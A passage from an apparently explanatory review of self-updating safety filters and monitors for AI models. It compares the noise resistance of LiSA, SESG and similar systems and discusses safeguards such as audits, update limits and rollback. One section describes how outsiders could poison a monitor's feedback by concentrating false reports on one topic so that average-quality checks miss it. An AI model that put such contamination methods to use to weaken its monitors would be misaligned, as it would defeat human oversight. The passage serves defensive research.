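|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| ReasoningBank (general rules, no evidence threshold) | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

With 20% wrong reports, removing LiSA's threshold lowered its score to 0.854, so the threshold accounts for most of its resistance to noise. The simulation was also easier than real use because the filter received reports both when it had blocked something harmless and when it had allowed something harmful. Outside the simulation, many of the harmful cases would go unreported.

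### Deliberate contamination

Anyone who can influence a monitor's training data may be able to influence the monitor. Outsiders could manipulate the traffic it learns from or the reports it relies on to make it ignore a kind of harm or block legitimate use. LiSA's test doesn't cover this, because its wrong labels were random, while deliberate errors can concentrate on one topic. If 30 of 1,000 reports are false, the overall error rate is 3%, but all 30 could be among the 50 reports on one topic, making most of those wrong. Checks on the average quality of reports would miss this.

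SESG relies on its human confirmation step, but Ming and colleagues don't test it against a deliberate attempt to poison the loop. Other safeguards have varying amounts of evidence behind them:

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits of unflagged cases | Misses that nobody reports | Simulations of fraud detection by Revelas and colleagues and Jie Deng |
| A fixed reference set | Gradual loss of older abilities | In production use in SESG, without a comparison version |
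| Limits on each update | Large changes based on little evidence | LiSA's threshold, tested against random errors; SESG's release rule, in production use |
| Rollback | A bad update that passed the other checks | Part of SESG's design, but the main text reports no case of withdrawing a released version |

SESG allows the score on an old threat to drop by up to five points from one version to the next, so a score of 96 could fall to 76 over four updates without breaking the rule. A fixed minimum score would prevent this. In practice, SESG's scores have held up well, and the F1 score on the first threat fell only from 96.7 to 96.2 over five further updates.

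Rollback is also easier in some designs than in others. Yang and colleagues updated one copy of AdaptiveGuard through ten attacks in sequence, so each version starts from what earlier versions learned. SESG retrains from the base model each time, so a rejected round doesn't affect later weights. But the data from every accepted round stay in the training set. If a contaminated batch is accepted, the developer can't fix the problem just by restoring an earlier version, and has to find and remove that batch before training again.
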